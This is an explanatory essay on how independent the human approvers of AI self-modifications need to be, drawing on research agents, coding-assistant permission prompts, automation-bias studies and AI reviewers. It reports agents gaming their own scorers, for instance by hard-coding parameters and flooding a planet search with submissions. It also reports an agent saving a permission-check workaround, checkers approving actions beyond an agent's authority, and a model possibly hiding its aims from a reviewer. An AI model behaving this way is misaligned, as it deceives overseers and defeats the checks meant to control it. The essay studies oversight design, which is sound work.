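# How independent must the humans who approve AI self-modifications be?

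## What is being approved, and what independence means

A self-modification is a lasting change to an AI system, or to its successor, that the AI itself wrote, proposed or carried out. Many plans for keeping such changes safe require a human to agree first. A prominent version of this rule comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an international initiative for scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists three Turing Award winners among the participants: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. It was published by FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed a ban on AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit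 human approval and assistance". The ban also covers AI systems that create new systems "of similar or greater abilities", which includes a model that builds its own successor. The participants said developers should have to show, by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross this line.

The participants did not specify who the approving human should be or what that person has to know. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy, gives a partial answer. They argue that a company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and why it believes them safe,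 by the time AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. They add that developers should not rely on an AI system to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

That recommendation sets a standard for what an approver understands. The other three deal with misuse of computing power, disclosure to governments and theft of software. None of the four covers whether the approver built the system, works for its maker or gains if the change goes ahead. An approver could meet the standard and still be in a poor position to refuse the change.

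### The kinds of change

An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, with little step-by-step direction) may notice a mistake halfway through a task and revise its plan, but that revision doesn't last beyond the task. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on the duties of company boards, separates such self-correction from changes that carry forward into later versions. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate the difference with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the trick without saving it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for it and applies it in later jobs. A model that trains on those jobs may then learn to do the same.

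Lasting changes fall into a rough order of reach:

1. The agent's notes and settings. An edit here affects later sessions of the same agent, and a person can usually read it and delete it.
2. Its tools and code. A new script or a rewritten control program alters what the agent can do in every task that calls on it.
3. The tests that grade it. A test that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions will go on favouring unsafe changes, so a single edit bears on every later choice between candidates.
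4. The training data and the training recipe, meaning the procedure and settings that turn data into a model. The effects spread through the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, where engineers struggle to trace or remove them.
5. The decision to train a successor or put one to use. Whatever the earlier changes left behind can pass into the new system.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) contains a similar ladder with risk ratings, from low for polishing a single answer to "high-very high" for changing the machinery that finds and judges improvements. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, so its ratings are informed opinion. Gong and colleagues are warier of ladders. They treat how long a change lasts, what it touches and how much of the process runs without people as separate dimensions that don't necessarily increase together.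 Their caution seems right, and it implies that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much scrutiny it deserves, since a two-line edit to a test can matter more than a large batch of new training data.

Gong and colleagues also split each round of improvement into three steps: generating candidate changes, selecting among them, and committing the winner. An approval gate, a point that a change cannot pass without consent, normally comes just before the commit step, so the human there sees only the candidates that survived selection. If an AI system ran the selection using tests it had itself revised, it has already made much of the decision by then.

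When such changes build on one another, the process is called recursive self-improvement: an AI system designs a better one, which in turn designs a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in a sceptical account, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The Associated Press reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to fully autonomous work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distinctions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew in 2015 between plain self-modification, which need not improve anything; weak recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing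 returns; and strong recursive self-improvement, which improves the capacity to improve. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and says in *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet", though its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026.

Human approval can matter before that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human staff, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, rather than consisting of one program rewriting itself. In that case, saying that a human is involved means little without specifying how much and where.

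### Five respects in which an approver can be independent

Independence is freedom from anything that would bias the approver's judgement. Engineers who check critical software have had to define it for decades. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divided it into technical, managerial and financial independence. For approving AI changes, a slightly finer division is useful: authorship, interest, appointment, information and judgement.

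Independence of authorship means that the approver did not build what is under review. On the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory developed the software and a separate one checked it. The National Research Council's committee thought this fresh viewpoint was critical for catching the subtle errors that developers' own tests miss, provided that the checkers also analysed the problem without the developers' influence. Many organisations use a weaker version called separation of duties, which bars any one person from both making a change and authorising it but still allows a close colleague to approve it. The post from Stanford Law School lists the absence of this separation among the design choices that make a self-improving system ungovernable, as when a company lets models move their own code into live use "without dual control".

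An approver has independence of interest if she gains nothing from approving the change. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks it, even if she never worked on the code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes the same conflict in whole companies, which compete on capability, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release, and whose safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

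Appointment concerns who chooses, pays and can dismiss the approver. It overlaps with interest, but an auditor who owns no shares in a company and doesn't care about its product may still want next year's contract. An office that reports to someone outside a project can also depend on that project for funding. At the Johnson Space Center, the safety and quality office reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of the office's budget for checking software. The National Research Council's committee therefore counted the office as managerially independent but financially dependent.

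Independence also covers information, meaning the approver's own access to the evidence. A reviewer has this if she runs the tests herself rather than reading the proposer's summary of them. The committee wanted checkers to use their own analysis tools where practical, because a shared tool can hide the same error from both sides. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties assessing AI may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack enough access to assess the risk, while the companies have the access but lack the credibility.

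Independence of judgement requires an approver to form a view before hearing anyone else's, for example by writing down a verdict before the project lead speaks at a meeting. The committee worried about reviewers who share the developers' checklists and attend the same meetings, since such a team risks "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". Blinded review helps by keeping approvers from knowing facts that could bias their verdict, such as whose work it is or which result people hope for. Precommitment helps by fixing the test, the pass mark and the consequence before the results are known. For example, a company might decide in March that any new model scoring below 95 on a safety test goes back for retraining, so that reviewers can't approve one that scores 93 in June because it came close.

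It is hard to have all five at once. US Air Force representatives told the committee that the further a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. Reviewers who sit with the developers learn of problems sooner and know the system better, but they are also most exposed to the group's opinion. Calling one approver "more independent" than another is often too vague to be useful, because an approver can be more independent in one respect and less in another.

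The power to stop a change is separate from all of these. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to set four conditions for a person who oversees an AI system: causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power here means the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, which excludes "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the person's decisions by default. An outside expert may be independent in every respect and still have her report ignored, while a chief executive with almost no independence can halt almost anything in the company.

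### Three ways an approval can be empty

Even when the approver can say no, approval may be no evidence that the change is sound. The approver may want the change approved, may not look at it, or may look in good faith and be unable to understand it. These correspond roughly to the conditions Sterz and colleagues set on intentions, self-control (which for them includes the ability to keep paying attention) and knowledge, respectively.

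Approvers may want to say yes because of their own interests or because of who appointed them. They may also fail to look closely, which requires no bad motive. They can fall into rubber-stamping, where approval becomes routine, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. A large volume of work makes the problem worse. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, which would give reviewers a reason to hurry.

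In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries that humans who approve each step of an AI-run process may at some point lose track of what is going on and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. This is an argument from analogy, not a measurement. The research that Sterz and colleagues review is more mixed. People often fail to detect a system's errors and sometimes override correct output, but in some documented cases they do catch the machine's mistakes.

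A hypothetical case shows how the three failures interact. An AI research agent proposes changing the training recipe for its company's next model by replacing a tenth of the human-written examples with two million examples it generated itself. In trials, the change cuts training costs by a fifth and raises coding scores. Nobody has noticed that the new examples also train the model to report a job as finished when it has only made the tests pass. The approver, Ana, leads the team. She has promised her managers the cheaper run, she has eleven other changes waiting, and she has no way to tell what a model will learn from two million examples.

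Suppose the company addresses Ana's stake in the outcome by giving the decision to Ben, who works in another division and gains nothing either way. Ben's queue is as long as Ana's, and the agent's summary is clear and confident. He approves the modification in four minutes. Even with a free afternoon, he would not have known what to search for.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the decision with Ana, clears her calendar for two days and requires her to read a thousand of the examples. She reads them, and each one looks fine. This is realistic. Gong and colleagues cite work in which generated data passed a behavioural trait from one model to another, although the trait was not explicit in the data. Ana still cannot see the problem, and because she still wants the run, she takes the thousand harmless-looking examples as proof that the data is safe.

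Alternatively, the company builds a tool that trains a small model on the new data and shows how its behaviour shifts, so Ana could understand the change. But she might skip the tool because eleven other changes are waiting, or she might run it, see a small rise in false reports of success, and put it down to noise because she has promised the cheaper run.

So each remedy addresses only one of the three failures. The last remedy has a further difficulty, because the people best able to understand a change are often those who designed it. A company looking for an approver who understands the change will therefore tend to choose someone who wants it approved.

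Nobody can inspect an approver's motives or attention directly, but contracts, budgets, access rights and records of past refusals leave traces. Five questions go after those traces, and they apply equally to an AI model, an aircraft and a bank's risk formula:

1. Who proposed the change?
2. Who approved it?
3. Who chose and paid the approver?
4. What could the approver see?
5. Could the approver stop it?

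The first two answers show whether the author and approver were the same person or close colleagues. The third bears on appointment and usually on interest, the fourth on information, and the fifth on power. None of the questions directly covers independence of judgement. The evidence for that is mostly whether the approver had settled on a view before learning what the proposer, the boss or the machine had concluded.

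## Research agents that edit their own code

The Infinity Machine is an AI agent that works on open research problems and can rewrite much of its own working code. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) reports running it on fourteen problems in October 2026 for about $180 in model fees. It beat the published record on four problems in quantum information. For instance, it found a 44-gate circuit that prepares a state used in quantum error correction in six layers, while the best published 44-gate circuit needed eight. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the agent and is the paper's only author. The paper describes the failures in as much detail as the successes.

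### From proposal to adoption

The system has two parts, a genome and a kernel. The genome is everything the agent may change: its written instructions, its tools, a playbook of lessons from past work, and the procedure it follows when improving itself. The kernel contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the version history, the budget and the rules for accepting edits. The agent cannot write to the kernel. An edit to the genome goes through five steps:

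1. A selection program picks an existing version of the genome to build on.
2. A "meta agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses. It proposes one limited edit, along with the evidence for it, the cause of the weakness and the improvement it predicts.
3. The kernel checks the scope of the edit. It rejects any edit that touches more than 12 files or alters a single byte of a kernel file.
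4. The kernel tests the edited agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that contains no scorer and no hidden data. There are three development tasks, such as colouring a graph, and two tasks held back from development.
5. The kernel adopts the edit if neither set of scores drops by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the edited agent costs at most 1.5 times as much to run. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the kernel sets the edit aside for a person to review.

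So far the system has gained nothing from its own edits, and every discovery came from the original genome. Only one edit reached grading. It came from a routine that turns past runs into lessons, since the meta agent had proposed no changes. The edit added four lessons to the playbook, such as running a one-minute pilot before committing to a long search. It raised the development score from 0.927 to 0.944, a gain within the noise given one run per task, and left the held-back score at a perfect 1.000. The kernel rejected the edit because the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50.

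Ganesan made the changes that did help. After a fruitless session on one quantum problem, Ganesan rewrote the list of search strategies for mathematical tasks by hand, and the next session set a record. Under the system's rules this was a change to the kernel, so it did not go through the gate, which restricts the agent but not its owner.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that self-editing can improve a research agent. Their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of an agent over eight days and kept seven. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that engineers at their company, Weco AI, had built by hand scored 0.749. The improvement carried over to four outside benchmarks. AIDE² used a fixed rule to decide whether to keep each rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues describe the resulting agents as complex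 and hard to interpret, so a human approver might have struggled to add much. One accepted rewrite added a rule for discounting lucky high scores. Someone reading it would have seen a sensible safeguard, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it, they found that it had never changed a choice.

### Why the scorer is off limits

Ganesan put into the kernel everything that would let the agent change its own grade. Even without any write access, agents exploited gaps in weak scorers four times, usually within a single round of search, and an agent with write access could create new gaps. One task asked for the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. An agent reached five. In the next session, agents lowered the count to one by writing the other four into the program as fixed constants, which the scorer did not count. In a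 search for unknown planets, the scorer did not cap credit for certain rare events, so an agent submitted 240 single dips in starlight and 39 pairs of dips.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic gate can be perfect if proposals may be any program, including programs that refer to the gate. A gate that always reaches a decision will sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is, even if the gate is hidden from the proposer. In the same model, accepted changes can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls.

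The proof does not cover systems that restrict what an edit can be. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes one in which the improving program writes its edits in a small language that has terms for policy rules, such as the threshold for sending an alert, but none for the machinery that evaluates edits. This restriction also limits the system to improving its policy rules.

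An earlier design, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gave the agent more freedom. The coding agent rewrote itself for 80 rounds, and its success rate on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. It could not alter the archive of past versions or the rule for choosing which one to develop next. Zhang and colleagues still documented cases in which the system gamed its own tests, and they suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. *Hyperagents* (2026) then made the mechanism that generates improvements editable too, an idea the Infinity Machine borrows. As designers make more of the system editable, the grader and the gate become the main parts left to protect.

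### The human gates and their replacements

The Infinity Machine involves a person at two points. One is the review of edits with suspiciously large gains, because a sudden jump may come from a broken test. In practice, no edit could have triggered this review, because it required a gain of 0.3 and the current version already scored 0.927 and 1.000 out of 1. The review would also miss an edit that gained 0.02 by exploiting the scorer, and a series of such edits could add up.

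The other gate depends on the kind of change. When an agent proposes a new evaluator (a program that scores solutions), the evaluator stays inactive until a person approves it. This is the better trigger, because a change to an evaluator can be harmful without producing a large jump.

In autonomous mode no person approves anything. One agent chooses an open problem and writes the scorer for it, and three machine checks take the place of human approval:

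- **Calibration.** The kernel runs the new scorer on cases with known answers. It must give valid solutions their correct values and must not reward invalid ones.
- **Adversarial audit.** Another agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to build false solutions that the scorer will accept. The kernel replays each attempt.
- **Blind re-check.** After the search, a fresh agent receives only the problem statement and the best solution. It writes its own checking program without ever seeing the scorer, so it cannot copy the scorer's mistakes. This is a form of blinded review, a method also common in medicine.

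The kernel puts the scorer into use after the calibration and the audit, but before the blind re-check. By the time the re-check tests the answer, the scorer has already guided the whole search.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, for $27.42 in total, and each run tied the existing record. In one run, the agent cited a record of 215 for a problem in coding theory, but the audit found that a public leaderboard already listed 223. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a public result and reported it as new.

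Another run concerned sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any set of inputs in order. Fewer comparisons are better, and the record for 31 inputs was 180. The agent wrote the scoring range backwards, so worse networks scored higher. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364.

All three checks missed this error. Calibration tested only whether the scorer counted comparisons correctly, which it did. The auditor assumed that the range ran the intended way and calculated a score of 0.545 for the existing record. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this conflicted with the score of 0.455 but did not find out why. The blind checker correctly confirmed that the network sorted its inputs, but it could not find the error because it could not see the scorer. The error did no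 damage because no search found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have ranked that network below the old record and left it out of the report.

Ganesan made the same mistake by hand when setting up a chip-design task, but cancelled the launch before any agent had run. A person catching the mistake once and machines missing it once is little evidence of which is more reliable, especially as Ganesan also wrote the scorers that agents had exploited. But the episode suggests that without a human, there is less chance of catching problems nobody anticipated. Each machine check tests only for something somebody thought of in advance, and nobody had thought to check whether a higher score meant a better result. Ganesan plans to add that check, which will fix this fault but not the next unforeseen one. A person can also make policy decisions, such as whether a small gain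 is worth twice the cost.

### Who should approve a new grader

In their 2026 survey of self-improving AI, Gong and colleagues argue that the power to approve lasting changes should be separate from the power to propose them. For changes to evaluators or to the update procedure itself, they argue that approval must also stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. This is a design principle that they do not test experimentally.

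They also warn that a different verifier is not necessarily an independent one. Two AI judges that learned from the same data may tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The same caution applies to AI reviewers in commercial coding tools. Agents can also miss the same information because they rely on the same sources, as happened in the Infinity Machine's third autonomous run. The agent that chose the problem and the agent that audited the choice both had to search the research literature for newer results. The same websites blocked both agents for sending too many requests, so the audit added no second source of information and the task went ahead on the basis of a single web page.

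Changes to the grader need a more independent approver than changes to what it grades. If an agent edits its tools, the existing grader can still measure the result, and anyone who distrusts the approver can rerun the test. If the grader itself changes, the scores it produces can't show that it is correct. The approver then has to judge what the grader should reward, which gives a biased approver much more influence. The approver also faces more temptation, because a more lenient grader passes candidates that the old one blocked.

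Gong and colleagues illustrate the effect of a bad grader with two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. A grader that always picks the second raises the risk ten percentage points above the proposals' average, although the proposals have not become worse.

Permanently freezing the grader would avoid this problem but create others. Ganesan rewrote the planet-search scorer four times, mostly to close loopholes and fix errors, and had to extend the chip-design scorer when designs reached the maximum score and further improvements could not raise it. In AIDE², one accepted rewrite worked around a flaw in a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but the decision to keep it depended on scores that it affected.

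Someone therefore has to judge new graders, and that person can use evidence from outside the loop. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring the same saved versions with the old grader and the new one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that the assessment should use protected evidence and compare the systems that each version of the grader would have kept. In the planet search, Ganesan rescored one unchanged list of claimed discoveries with a stricter scorer, and its total fell from 94.5 to 30.5. The comparison alone does not establish which scorer was right, but examining the claims did, because the old scorer had accepted dips in starlight of 500% or more, and no planet can dim a star by more than 100%.

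An approver, whether software or a person, may be a poor one even if the update cannot alter it. The update could not alter the kernel, yet the kernel installed the backwards scorer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the boundary on what may change from the boundary on who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. The Infinity Machine defines the first boundary very precisely, but authority under the second ultimately rests with one person.

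Ganesan wrote the kernel, the acceptance rules and most of the scorers, with help from Claude, the model family that also powers the agent. The agent proposes edits, the rules determine which are accepted, and Ganesan reviews the exceptions. Nobody else appointed Ganesan as approver. Ganesan can read every hidden score and notebook and can stop any run. The approver therefore has full information and power, but is not independent in authorship, interest or appointment.

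This arrangement is common in such projects. Zhang and colleagues monitored their own system's code changes, and the team that built AIDE² also set its acceptance rule. This is hard to object to in a small sandboxed experiment, since few outsiders would understand the system well enough to help. Some outside checking is still possible. To confirm one of the quantum results, Ganesan ran an unmodified certification program that the previous record holders had written for their own work. They had no stake in the new result, which did not exist when they wrote the program. Edits to the agent itself were judged only by tasks and thresholds that its builder had chosen.

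## Coding assistants that ask permission

Ganesan's system seldom needs a person's consent, whereas most commercial coding assistants started out by waiting for approval before running a command or changing a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. The agent proposes an action, and whoever is using the tool decides whether to approve it. The user can read the command and refuse it with a keystroke, but nobody outside the project appoints or pays that person to review anything. Few of these commands are self-modifications, but such tools now write much of the code behind the next generation of models, and the permission prompt is the approval gate people meet most often.

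Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

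A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve those 97. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design. To find out whether users read the prompts, someone has to plant a command that they ought to refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic had a research vendor study 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

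Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain that decline, but not why about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on.

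The testers didn't own the code, would not have suffered from the damage and gained nothing from the particular command they approved. The study therefore shows that inattention can make approval fail badly even without a conflict of interest. It doesn't show what a developer would do with her own database at risk. She might read more carefully or be in a hurry to finish.

Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

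Anthropic, which commissioned the study, also sells the classifier that would replace human reviewers. It published the result in the post announcing that this classifier, called auto mode, would become the default. The single commands in the test were clear-cut, which suits a classifier that works from written rules. The post gives no false-alarm rate for either side in the experiment, so the classifier could have scored well by blocking too much. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes that explanation unlikely, because it reports that the classifier then in use wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

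In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but still wants more independent confirmation, chiefly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

### What a person adds as a second check

A common proposal is to have a machine screen every action, with a human as backup. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of that idea. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

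| Who caught the dangerous command | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 137 | 127 |
| Classifier only | 800 | 810 |
| Tester only | 6 | 16 |
| Neither | 110 | 100 |

A gate that required consent from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Adding the person raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The right-hand column is calculated as if testers were equally likely to catch a command whether or not the classifier blocked it. On that assumption, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They actually caught 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The errors are correlated, meaning that both approvers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If all the commands had been equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The likely explanation is that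 some commands look harmless to both people and machines. If the vendor reused a few commands across many sessions, one or two deceptive ones could account for most of the pattern.

The testers were a weak second check mainly because they caught so few commands, and less because their errors were correlated with the classifier's. If the errors had been fully independent, the total caught would have risen to only 953, or 90.5%. A reviewer who caught 80% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier would have added 93. Choosing a human whose mistakes differ from the machine's will help little unless that person is also paying attention.

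Which cases reach the person also matters, because someone who reviews only what a machine flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This spares the user routine prompts, which might keep her more alert, but most of the 116 commands that the classifier passed would have run without her seeing them.

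### Why people miss what is in front of them

Psychologists were studying this kind of failure long before coding agents existed. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

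The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still failed to check them.

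The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others. The aid improved the average but made people worse at the cases where it failed, which are the cases that justify having a human approver. A permission prompt resembles the events with wrong instructions, because the agent in effect recommends a command by proposing it, and the evidence against the command may be in the text.

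Detection is even harder when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap in a game where players searched for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

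Dangerous commands are also rare, but rarity alone can't explain Anthropic's result, because Wolfe's participants still found 70% of the rarest targets. They knew what they were looking for, while nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for anything.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have disappointed. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and neither did using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the image they had skipped. Incentives work somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

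Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They gave 102 students 250 searches, a tenth of which contained a target, and added 50 practice searches with feedback on whether the students had been right. The students then found more of the real targets. Further experiments showed that the benefit came from a belief that targets were more common, and that it was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones. Airports already insert images of weapons into luggage scans and retrain screeners who miss too many. An AI company could likewise plant bad changes in an approver's queue, which would also show whether the approver was reading them. But this would mostly help the approver spot kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of.

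Another remedy is to make approvers answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on some pilots made no significant difference, although pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more. That may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. If so, requiring a signature on every approval won't make casual reviewers more careful.

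Recent studies of programmers also suggest that people can check code and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed and sometimes code with a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw the evidence but misread it. One of the regular AI users whom the researchers had interviewed beforehand said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

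Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent's work depends on how much they trust it, how important the task is and how much time they have. They warn tool designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

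Mistakes that get past the permission prompt may also go unnoticed later. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of the developers studied kept logs of what their agents did or audited them.

### The case for an AI approver

If attention is the problem, there is an obvious argument for giving the job to an AI, which doesn't tire. OpenAI did this in April 2026 with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and when it needs to act outside, a second AI agent decides whether it may. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for the user after the other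 three.

That is an approval rate of 99%, higher than that of the people answering Claude Code's prompts. A good reviewer differs from a rubber stamp in which requests it refuses. On artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went further than the user intended and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks.

Trębacz and colleagues argue for separation of duties between two AI systems. The main agent is trained to complete its task, so it may treat an approval gate as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only task is the review. They acknowledge that a model strategically hiding its aims could still make a harmful request look benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not apply.

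Anthropic adds a form of blinded review. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision for the worse, or the output of the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. This result is relevant to Conitzer's worry about humans who let an AI continue because it argues that it is safe. Engineers can remove the AI's argument before a machine reviewer receives it, but a person who has been watching the session has already read it.

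An AI reviewer is also easier to test and repair, and a company can improve it faster than it can make its users more vigilant. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a second set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

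The change has spread quickly, and by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice fits Anthropic's study only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed commands.

### Blind spots in common

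The main objection to AI approvers is that they may fail on the same cases as the AI they check. Gong and colleagues raised this concern about judges trained on the same data. For coding agents, the best evidence instead concerns failures that happen because the agent and reviewer are missing the same information.

The classifier looks far weaker when the danger depends on the situation rather than the command. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests that deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The April 2026 version of auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Yang, Zhou and colleagues later ran the same tasks on three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automated checkers approved 54% of the forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's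 Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range. The agent proposes deleting files that belong to a colleague, and the checker approves because nothing in the request limits the job to the user's own files. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so even a more intelligent checker could not reliably infer those rules. Stronger checking models from the same companies made no fewer mistakes in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model appeared to make fewer mistakes, but only because it declined to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

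When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the checkers' miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. The checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents ran the tasks again with that sentence included, no agent proposed a forbidden action.

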